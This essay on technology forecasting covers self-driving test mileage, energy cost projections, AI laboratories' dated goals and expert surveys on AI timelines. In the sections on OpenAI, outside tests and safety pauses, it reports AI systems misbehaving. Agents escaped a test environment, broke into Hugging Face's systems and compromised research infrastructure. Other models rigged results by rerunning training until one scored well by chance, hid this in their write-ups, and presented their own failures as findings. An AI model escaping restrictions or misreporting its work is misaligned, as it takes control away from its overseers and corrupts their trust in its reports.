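Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that an automated car does better, its maker must test it over enough miles without a fatal accident that a car only as good as a human would have just a 5% chance of doing the same. The distance required is about 300 million miles, which is ln 20 (about 3) times the average distance between fatal accidents for human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need almost 14 years to cover it.

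The required test distance is longer if the car is safer than a human driver but not perfect. Suppose it has 20% fewer fatal accidents. Over a distance in which human drivers would have D fatal accidents, the car would have about 0.8D. Chance makes this count vary by about √D, so for 95% confidence the difference of 0.2D has to be at least 1.64√D. This gives a D of about 68, or nearly 7 billion miles. At that distance, a car that really is 20% safer would have only about a 50% chance of passing the test.

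Engineers can get earlier evidence from minor crashes, which are hundreds of times more common than deadly ones. A much shorter test can show whether a car avoids them, although the car might still handle a rare deadly situation badly. Simulation adds mileage cheaply but covers only the situations somebody thought to include. Authorities can also allow a service before the statistics are complete, as some American states did. If Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides average five miles each, its taxis cover about 100 million miles a year and would pass 300 million in three years. A commercial service can therefore collect the evidence much faster than a test fleet. The need for mileage delays wide use more than it delays a first service, which matches the record for driverless taxis.

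The first driverless ride services also had a good deal of help. In a yearly review of dated predictions, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2020) reports that before Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public, a remote employee watched over every ride, the company chose the passengers in advance, and the cars did not run in the rain. Brooks gives separate dates for demonstrations and products. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, he expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

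### Liability and type approval

To sell a car in Europe, a carmaker needs type approval, an official certificate that the model meets the technical rules. The 2015 ERTRAC roadmap points out that United Nations regulations on steering and lighting would have to change before anyone could sell a level 3 car. Countries would also have to adapt their traffic laws, which follow an international treaty, the Vienna Convention. Liability was another obstacle, because a driver who has to watch the road is usually responsible for a crash, but the manufacturer may have to pay if the car allows the driver to look away. The task force called the open legal questions "an inherent bottleneck", but most of its members had no power to settle them.

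Agrawal and colleagues explain that federal guidance on automated vehicles in the United States was not enforceable and that each state made its own rules. Michigan, for instance, required special licence plates, but Virginia did not. Many people in the industry considered regulation the biggest barrier to mass deployment.

Underwood's panel also rated the barriers to full automation, but the results don't show whether the legal barriers, liability and regulation, were among the hardest or the easiest. The average scores were 4.88 for technology, 4.33 for liability, 4.27 for regulation and 3.47 for cost, with consumer and social acceptance below 2.5. The instructions defined 1 as the most difficult barrier and 5 as the least difficult, which would make technology the easiest problem. But Underwood's discussion of the conference results treats the barriers with the highest scores as the most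 difficult.

The international rules for level 3 arrived only in 2021, so the law could account for the whole two-year slip in the EPoSS date for automated driving in traffic jams. But it doesn't explain why carmakers later withdrew the feature, which was legal by then, or why nobody sells a private car with level 4 in the American states where driverless taxis already operate. Lawmakers may also wait for a working product before they write detailed rules, in which case late technology is part of the reason the law is late.

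### Experts who were too cautious

Energy forecasters have made the opposite mistake, expecting costs to fall more slowly than they did. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from expert surveys and from models that extend past trends. According to a summary by the climate research centre CMCC, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the median forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies. The experts did worse than the models, and actual costs fell outside the experts' stated ranges much more often.

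Solar power is the extreme case of progress arriving earlier than projected. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, made by nine teams whose models inform climate policy. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, the cost fell by 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. At the actual average pace, the fall projected for ten years would have taken about 1.6 years, a relative slip of −0.84. The teams call these figures projections rather than forecasts, but policymakers used them to plan.

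Wind experts were also too cautious. In a 2015 survey, they expected costs to fall by 24–30% by 2030. Five years later, costs had fallen so much faster than expected that experts' forecasts of future costs were 50% lower than in the 2015 survey, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021).

Part of the cause was technical. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* suggests that modellers used outdated data and did not account for how costs tend to fall as production grows. They also built in "floor costs", levels below which modelled prices could not go, but Way and colleagues show that actual solar prices repeatedly fell below them. Social pressure may also have contributed. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though this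 had already happened with solar.

The six costs are weaker evidence than six independent cases would be, because the same events probably lowered several of them at once. Meng and colleagues attribute the errors largely to policies and market changes that affected the whole energy sector. Their comparison also covers at most ten years. Still, *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections remain too pessimistic, above all for solar power and batteries, so modellers have been slow to correct the error.

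### Trends and thresholds

Unlike automated driving, feature size and solar costs are quantities with a long record of steady improvement. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for such trends on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law, which ties cost to total production, gave the best forecasts. Experts may be too cautious about these trends because they can see the obstacles to the current method but not the methods that will replace it. A self-driving car, by contrast, has to reach a threshold of reliability in uncontrolled surroundings, where the rarest problems take the longest to solve.

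This suggests the hypothesis that technologies that improve along steady, measured trends arrive earlier than experts predict, while those that must become reliable in open surroundings arrive later. The chip, energy and driving records provide nine cases for testing it.

| Case | Expected under the hypothesis | Actual arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Chip feature size, 1992 roadmap | early | on time or early |
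| Solar costs | early | early |
| Wind costs | early | early |
| Memory per chip | early | late |
| Clock speed for 2010 and later | early | late |
| Gate length, 2009 roadmap | early | late |
| Level 3 driving on motorways | late | late |
| Level 4 in private cars on motorways | late | late |
| Driverless taxis in cities | late | early |

The hypothesis is right in five of the nine cases if "on time or early" counts as early. It is wrong for three of the six trends and one of the three thresholds. That is barely better than chance, and the cases are well-known successes and failures rather than a fair sample.

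Each of the three chip trends that failed depended on something that ended. Memory makers stopped enlarging their chips because customers would not pay for larger ones, higher clock speeds needed ever lower voltages, and shorter gates needed silicon too thin to carry current well. A better rule might be that experts are too cautious about a trend when engineers have several ways to continue it and buyers want it to continue. But that rule comes from these cases, so only new ones can test it.

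Driverless taxis are the most serious exception among the thresholds. Underwood's panel chose 2025 for high automation, even though its definition allowed for restricted areas. That weakens the objection that Waymo did not face fully open surroundings because it mapped its streets, avoided bad weather at first and had staff watching remotely. Brooks was further off, and his forecast shows that someone who knows demonstrations mislead people can correct for it too much. In 2018, hoping to dampen what he saw as exaggerated hopes, he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's service in San Francisco met that description by early 2026 at the latest, at least six years before his earliest date.

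EUV and 450-millimetre wafers, both very late, fall outside the hypothesis because each was a specific method with no long trend, meant for use inside a factory rather than in open surroundings. Nuclear power has a long cost record, but not one of steady improvement. Way and colleagues report that its costs have risen, that the cost of capturing and storing carbon dioxide has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use, and that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. A forecaster who expected every measured cost to be lower than experts predicted would have been badly wrong about nuclear reactors.

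The design of a product may be a better guide to the direction of forecast errors than the distinction between trends and thresholds. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* notes that experts estimate future costs poorly, especially for new technologies, but can reliably judge how complex a design is and how much each unit must be adapted to its site. A 2024 study used such judgements to forecast costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, and its ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83–100%. Factories make identical solar panels by the million, while builders adapt each nuclear plant to its site. This difference fits the direction of experts' errors on the two technologies.

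## The dated goals of AI laboratories

An AI laboratory that publishes a date for a capability picks the year, defines success, does most of the work towards the milestone and reports the result. For the chip roadmap, hundreds of experts from competing firms shared these tasks. The laboratory can start without waiting for rivals or lawmakers to agree, which removes some of the usual causes of delay. But outsiders have less to check than they did when Mercedes began selling a level 3 car, because only the laboratory's own staff can see most of what an AI system contributes to its research.

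### OpenAI's two dates

In a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to run these systems on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, and warned that "we may totally fail at this goal". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that he also called both dates "plausible". The dates are therefore targets rather than forecasts, though The Information described them at the time as a very specific prediction.

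By 29 September 2026 Altman was also calling the first goal a prediction. According to *'We now have an AI research intern'* (Constantin, 2026), he told an audience of developers that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would reach this goal within 12 months. If a company calls its targets predictions only after meeting them, it will seem to forecast better than it does, because the targets it misses are not counted as predictions.

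The first date was close to what a plain extrapolation would have given. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take humans. Its original chart showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best public model of August 2025, GPT-5, completed tasks of a little over two hours about half the time. Over the 13 months to September 2026, that trend multiplies the length by

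2^(13/4) ≈ 9.5

which gives about 22 hours, or nearly three working days. OpenAI's goal therefore needed the recent pace to continue but did not need a leap beyond it. The trend came mostly from software tasks that a computer can check, so it says less about the rest of a researcher's job.

### The claim of September 2026

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 6 September that it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's account, it met the goal on time, with a lead time of about 11 months.

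The definition leaves out how often the system must succeed and how much help it may have. A system would arguably qualify whether it completed one in ten three-day tasks or nine in ten.

The figure that drew most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, as of mid-August. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the humans' working time. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts the August figure to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight human hours. This total includes agents running in parallel and the helpers they start. It measures how long the software runs, not how much research it produces, so a slow agent that spends all night on a failed experiment raises it.

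OpenAI had similar reservations about its own data. Each active experimenter was running more experiments in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown greatly. In July it had published other measures of use and warned that they "do not measure research progress on their own", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*.

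Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks set by its researchers, excluding those with uncertain outcomes, and found that success generally rose between January and July. But humans had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks and half of those successes needed help, they would have completed 35% alone. That would fit with what OpenAI reported at the September event. Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead, said the company's models complete more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help.

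OpenAI also sorted its agents' work using a list of over sixty research tasks written by Epoch AI, an independent research group. Writing code was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring of training runs had since grown, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. The evidence fits the claim as OpenAI worded it, because the definition allows for people to choose the questions and judge the answers, which they still do.

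### How the wording changed

OpenAI described both goals differently in 2026 than in 2025. The 2025 column is based on The Decoder's account of the roadmap that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki presented.

| Goal | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intern, September 2026 | significantly speeds up human researchers | carries out well-defined tasks under human direction |
| Researcher, March 2028 | fully autonomous, runs independent research projects | works under human supervision |

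OpenAI changed its definition of the intern from an effect on research to a type of task. The effect is harder to show, and OpenAI says only that its findings are consistent with a widespread impression among its staff that the tools are "meaningfully accelerating" research. Some people had understood the 2025 goal to be even more ambitious. For example, a second-hand summary in Aigazine said the intern would make some discoveries on its own.

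The change to the 2028 goal could matter more. The two versions are compatible, because an autonomous researcher can still have a supervisor. But the new version is easier to meet, because a system that needs a person's approval at every stage also works under supervision. OpenAI may have changed the wording for safety rather than to make the goal easier, after incidents that summer in which its agents broke out of their restrictions. Altman had already said in 2025 that the company would "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Anyone who scores the goal in 2028 should give a result for both versions.

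### Outside tests of AI research

Researchers outside OpenAI have tested related abilities, mostly on work that is less clearly defined than an intern's. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

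The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model credit unspent. They asked other AI systems for dozens of reviews, none of which recommended acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, repeated nearly all of these failings on one of the two questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Still, with scores this low, bias is unlikely to have changed the verdict.

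*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower task set by Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the testers adjusted for its slower training and excluded improvements that came from luck. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

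Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups hid this or mentioned it only in passing. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model whose training data probably included the paper, did best but still fell short of the original. This suggests that carrying out a known idea is also difficult for these models, though the test covers only one invention.

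In a third project, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a chart or planning a study. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these two newer models also fell short of the standard for an employee's work.

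None of these results contradicts OpenAI's claim about an intern. Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined tasks, and the engineering in the study by Kirgis and colleagues is much of what an intern would do. The agents also had no human supervisor, who might have told them on the first day that their datasets were too small. OpenAI's staff may also have had stronger models than the testers could use.

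The tests are stronger evidence that the 2028 goal is not nearly met, because they measure the judgement an independent researcher needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models progressed quickly in METR's latest tests but that this progress is getting harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

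### Who checks the result

Some outside checks happen inside the laboratories and on their terms. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication. After discarding some of the data, METR estimated the length of task the model could complete at 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. R&D World quotes METR's warning that none of its numbers was a robust measurement. METR did conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

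In the autumn, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have an independent opinion but cannot check how METR reached it.

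A laboratory's incentives also differ from one document to another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated in July that no model in the family reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's safety framework describes that threshold roughly as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and crossing it brings extra safeguards. In September, OpenAI announced its intern. Both statements can be true, since an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer and the company had newer models by then. But OpenAI had reason to be more cautious about claiming capability in the system card than in the announcement.

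Where a company makes a claim also matters. In July OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the final training of a smaller model, Luna, after a brief prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol had identified the training settings, selected the GPUs and run the script. The article was later updated with context from an employee. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card does not mention this work.

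### Other dated statements

Leaders of AI companies have made many looser predictions in essays, interviews and posts. The table lists some of the better known.

| Statement | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2027 | team disbanded in May 2024, problems unsolved |
| Elon Musk (xAI), March 2024: AI probably smarter than any single human | end of 2025 | missed |
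| Altman, January 2025: agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | end of 2025 | at most in programming |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | on some teams at Anthropic, not in general |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | nearly true at leading laboratories by May 2026 |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI | late 2026 or early 2027 | not yet, but still within the period |
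| Altman, June 2025: systems that find new insights likely | 2026 | met in mathematics |

Musk's date is the clearest miss. It was set 21 months ahead and has passed by at least 11 months, a relative slip of at least 0.5. Altman's prediction about the workforce was right about the direction, but its date was too early. When the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%.

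The accuracy of the predictions about code depends on whose code is meant. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that the vast majority of people he met at leading laboratories and around Silicon Valley "now code entirely through AI systems". If he is right, Amodei's forecast for March 2026 was at most two months late for that group, a relative slip of no more than 0.17. But Amodei had not limited the forecast to that group, and most of the world's programmers work elsewhere.

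In a submission to the White House, Anthropic described powerful AI as systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, use a computer as a person does, and work alone on tasks for days or weeks. Today's models do some of this. Patwardhan credits OpenAI's models with helping to solve more than 100 mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Yet Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, applied an easier standard to Anthropic's newest model in November. He asked whether it is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and concluded that it is "almost" there. If the forecast date of early 2027 means March, Anthropic's lead time was two years. Under Fye and colleagues' 30% rule, the forecast would still count as a success if such systems arrived by about October 2027.

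OpenAI's 2023 alignment goal is due next summer, but the company has effectively abandoned it in that form. It had promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to a team that would first build an automated alignment researcher. The team's two leaders left within a year. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

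The companies did best on narrow statements about software and mathematics, where a computer can check much of the work, and worst on statements about the whole economy or intelligence in general. This comparison rests on a few memorable quotations, several of which contain a "may" that makes them hard to prove wrong. People also sometimes expect AI capabilities to arrive later than they do. A METR employee who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence made forecasts for 2026 in January and by February found those for software engineering much too conservative.

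### Whether investment makes the dates come true

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that OpenAI announced its two dates together with a plan to spend $1.4 trillion on computing. Aigazine puts the committed capacity at over 30 gigawatts, which works out at up to $47 billion per gigawatt, and names Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and SoftBank among the partners. Chip makers and data-centre builders have to commit money long before a laboratory can use the result, much like the machine builder in the two-firm game. A date by which OpenAI expects to need huge amounts of computing gives them a reason to build, but a signed order is a much stronger reason.

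The spending could hardly have determined whether OpenAI met its September 2026 goal. Large data centres usually take more than a year to build, so few of those OpenAI planned in October 2025 could have been running by then. They can contribute more to the 2028 goal. Altman called the two goals the "core thrust" of the research programme, which suggests that OpenAI used them to coordinate its own teams at least as much as its suppliers.

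A laboratory that expects a competitor to have an automated researcher in 2028 has a reason to aim for 2027, much as chip makers tried to beat the roadmap. Anthropic's date for powerful AI was already earlier than OpenAI's date for its automated researcher. Engadget reports that Anthropic has called on the industry to slow down so that AI does not reach the point of developing its own successor. But any company that slows down alone risks falling behind.

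AI research has one way of fulfilling its own forecasts that chip-making had only to a small degree, since each new model can help to build the next. If progress stayed at twice its old rate, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the 17 months from October 2026 to March 2028 would bring 34 months of progress at the old rate. But the parts of the work that AI cannot speed up soon become the limit. Suppose that coding and running experiments take 60% of researchers' time and agents make them ten times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

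1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/10) ≈ 2.2

and even infinitely fast agents would raise that only to 2.5. OpenAI likewise expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks.

Money also helps less when judgement is the obstacle. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left much of their budget unused, and Fable 5 used thousands of dollars' worth of computing without finding a useful method. Investment makes it more likely that the chips will be ready in 2028, but the models may still be unable to choose which experiments are worth running on them.

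### Pauses, and capabilities that stay inside

Safety problems, however, slowed some of OpenAI's work in the summer of 2026. Its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. On 7 August it further restricted work on its Astra models because of early evidence that they might have critical cyberattack abilities.

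The restrictions delayed particular models much more than they slowed research as a whole. In the week after 7 August, the computing power that OpenAI assigned to Astra models fell by 59.2%, but the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total for this kind of training, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says that computing power freed by new controls will naturally be put to other uses. The company still announced its intern in the first week of September. The pause lasted two weeks, about 4% of the goal's lead time, which is too short to show how a long pause would affect a published date.

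In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to a model it had already released. Constantin reports that Altman said the update had done a little worse on a few of the company's evaluations and that OpenAI shelved it out of an abundance of caution. Customers instead received GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision delayed their access by weeks but didn't change when the capability first existed, because OpenAI had already built and tested the model.

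A laboratory's date can refer to a system that works in-house, one that outsiders have tested, or one that customers can use. OpenAI's two goals concern its own research, so it can meet them without a public release. Safety rules may lengthen the delay between internal use and release, since they can hold back a release while allowing at least some internal work to continue. OpenAI could truthfully announce an automated researcher in March 2028 and offer it to nobody else, so a university or competitor that wants to use one should plan for a later date.

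## Expert surveys and forecasting panels on AI

The laboratories' dates come from people building the systems, while surveys collect dates from a wider group, most of whom have no product to launch. The organiser asks each expert for probabilities and pools the answers, instead of having a committee agree on a single year. Nobody has to act on the result, and suppliers don't build machines to meet it, so the coordination effect can hardly explain a correct answer. Respondents usually answer alone, unlike the panel in the Delphi survey on cars, and the questions have fixed wording, so anyone can score the answers later.

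### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran its first large survey in 2016. It wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2022 it received 738 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in October 2023 the group widened the survey to six conferences and journals, offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work, and heard from 2,778 people, or 15% of those it had contacted.

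The main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A second question, about the "full automation of labor", has nearly the same wording but covers every occupation instead of every task. Both questions are about when this will be feasible, not when companies will adopt it. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and averages the curves.

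| Pooled forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, a drift of about −0.2. It then moved 13 years earlier, a drift of about −11, in the next 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Forecasts for single tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Researchers had evidently not seen 13 years' worth of unexpected progress on those tasks, so the large jump may owe more to a change of mood than to new evidence about particular abilities.

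In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare forecast dates for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and find that 15 had moved later. The dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople had also moved later, but the date for AI researchers had moved earlier.

In random samples of respondents and non-respondents, people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The survey therefore probably has too few people who had seen unreleased models, which matters for forecasting.

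### How the wording changes the date

The 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do every job 69 years after they can do every task, even though jobs consist of tasks. The gap was more than 60 years in the earlier surveys too, and the researchers cannot fully explain it. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents gave dates for the automation of four specific jobs and named one job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a real surgeon or shop assistant may make full automation seem further away. When asked which job would be among the last, respondents most often named one in the category "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers.

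Grace and colleagues also tested a smaller change in how they asked the question. They asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They gave the other half fixed years and asked for the chance by each. In 2023 the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The researchers don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight both equally to get their estimate of 2047 for a 50% chance.

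The survey gives dates of 2040, 2057 and 2116 for almost the same event, depending on how the question is worded. The wording affected the forecasts more than everything researchers learned between 2016 and 2022 did.

Pooling the answers requires further choices, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Suppose three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2035 at 60%, 55% and 5%. The average is 40%, so the pooled 50% date falls after 2035, even though two of the three think the milestone is more likely than not to arrive by then. AI Impacts averages in this way, which gives a few very sceptical people a large influence on the date, more than they would have with a median.

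### Mathematics came decades early

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Researchers gave 33 of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The task they placed furthest away, at 27 years (2050), was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. The next furthest, at 22 years (2045), was routinely proving theorems good enough for a top journal.

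On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified the proof the next day. Measured against 2050, this is a slip of −24 years and a relative slip of −0.89, close to the lowest possible score of −1.

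However, the survey's milestone requires a machine to solve such a problem "without more input from humans". In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". On a strict reading, the proof therefore does not meet the milestone.

OpenAI's results of October 2026 fit the survey's wording better. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and posted solutions or progress on 372 of them. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) counts hundreds of important open problems solved by that month, after the solution of another Millennium problem in September. A machine that receives a list of open problems and solves some of them without further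 help is very nearly what the survey describes. The milestone therefore arrived in 2026 whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is counted, and the slip is the same either way.

The forecast for publishable theorems is harder to score because the machine must also come up with the theorems itself, and OpenAI's model worked on questions that people had already posed. If that counts, the slip is −19 years and the relative slip is −0.86. Otherwise, the milestone is still open, though the half that looks harder, proving the theorems, is done.

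A 50% date in 2050 leaves some chance of a much earlier arrival. For high-level machine intelligence, the pooled forecast was a 10% chance within four years and 50% within 24. If the answers about the open mathematics problem had a similar spread, researchers gave it at most about a 10% chance of being solved within three years. One event that unlikely is a surprise, but it doesn't prove that the forecasting was bad. AI still can't do some of the other tasks that researchers gave late dates. They gave 19 years for carrying out a machine-learning study and writing it up for a leading conference, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at this in 2026. They gave 17 years for installing the wiring in a new house, which no robot can yet do alone.

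The mathematics forecast did not improve with time. According to Todd, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers again in December 2024, and their median date for the open problem was about 2054, four years later than in 2023. When a forecast date moves later, it is usually a sign that the date is too early, but this one moved later when the event was less than two years away.

### The Persuasion Tournament

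The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, brought experts together with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting mostly political events. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants earned rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

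AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that the two groups had given to this and to the scores that AI reached on three written tests:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
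|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Brier score, a common way to score such answers, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a forecast that was certain and wrong. On the Olympiad question, the experts scored (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84 and the superforecasters (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%.

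If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 32,000. But faster progress in language models led to all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The tournament shows that both groups misjudged the pace of AI between 2022 and 2025, but not that they would misjudge it in another period.

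Across all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts did better on AI, so the superforecasters probably did better on other subjects. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but even the medians did not clearly beat a simple extension of the current trend. The institute says such simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur.

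The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. A general habit of caution therefore doesn't explain why the participants underestimated progress in AI.

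The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

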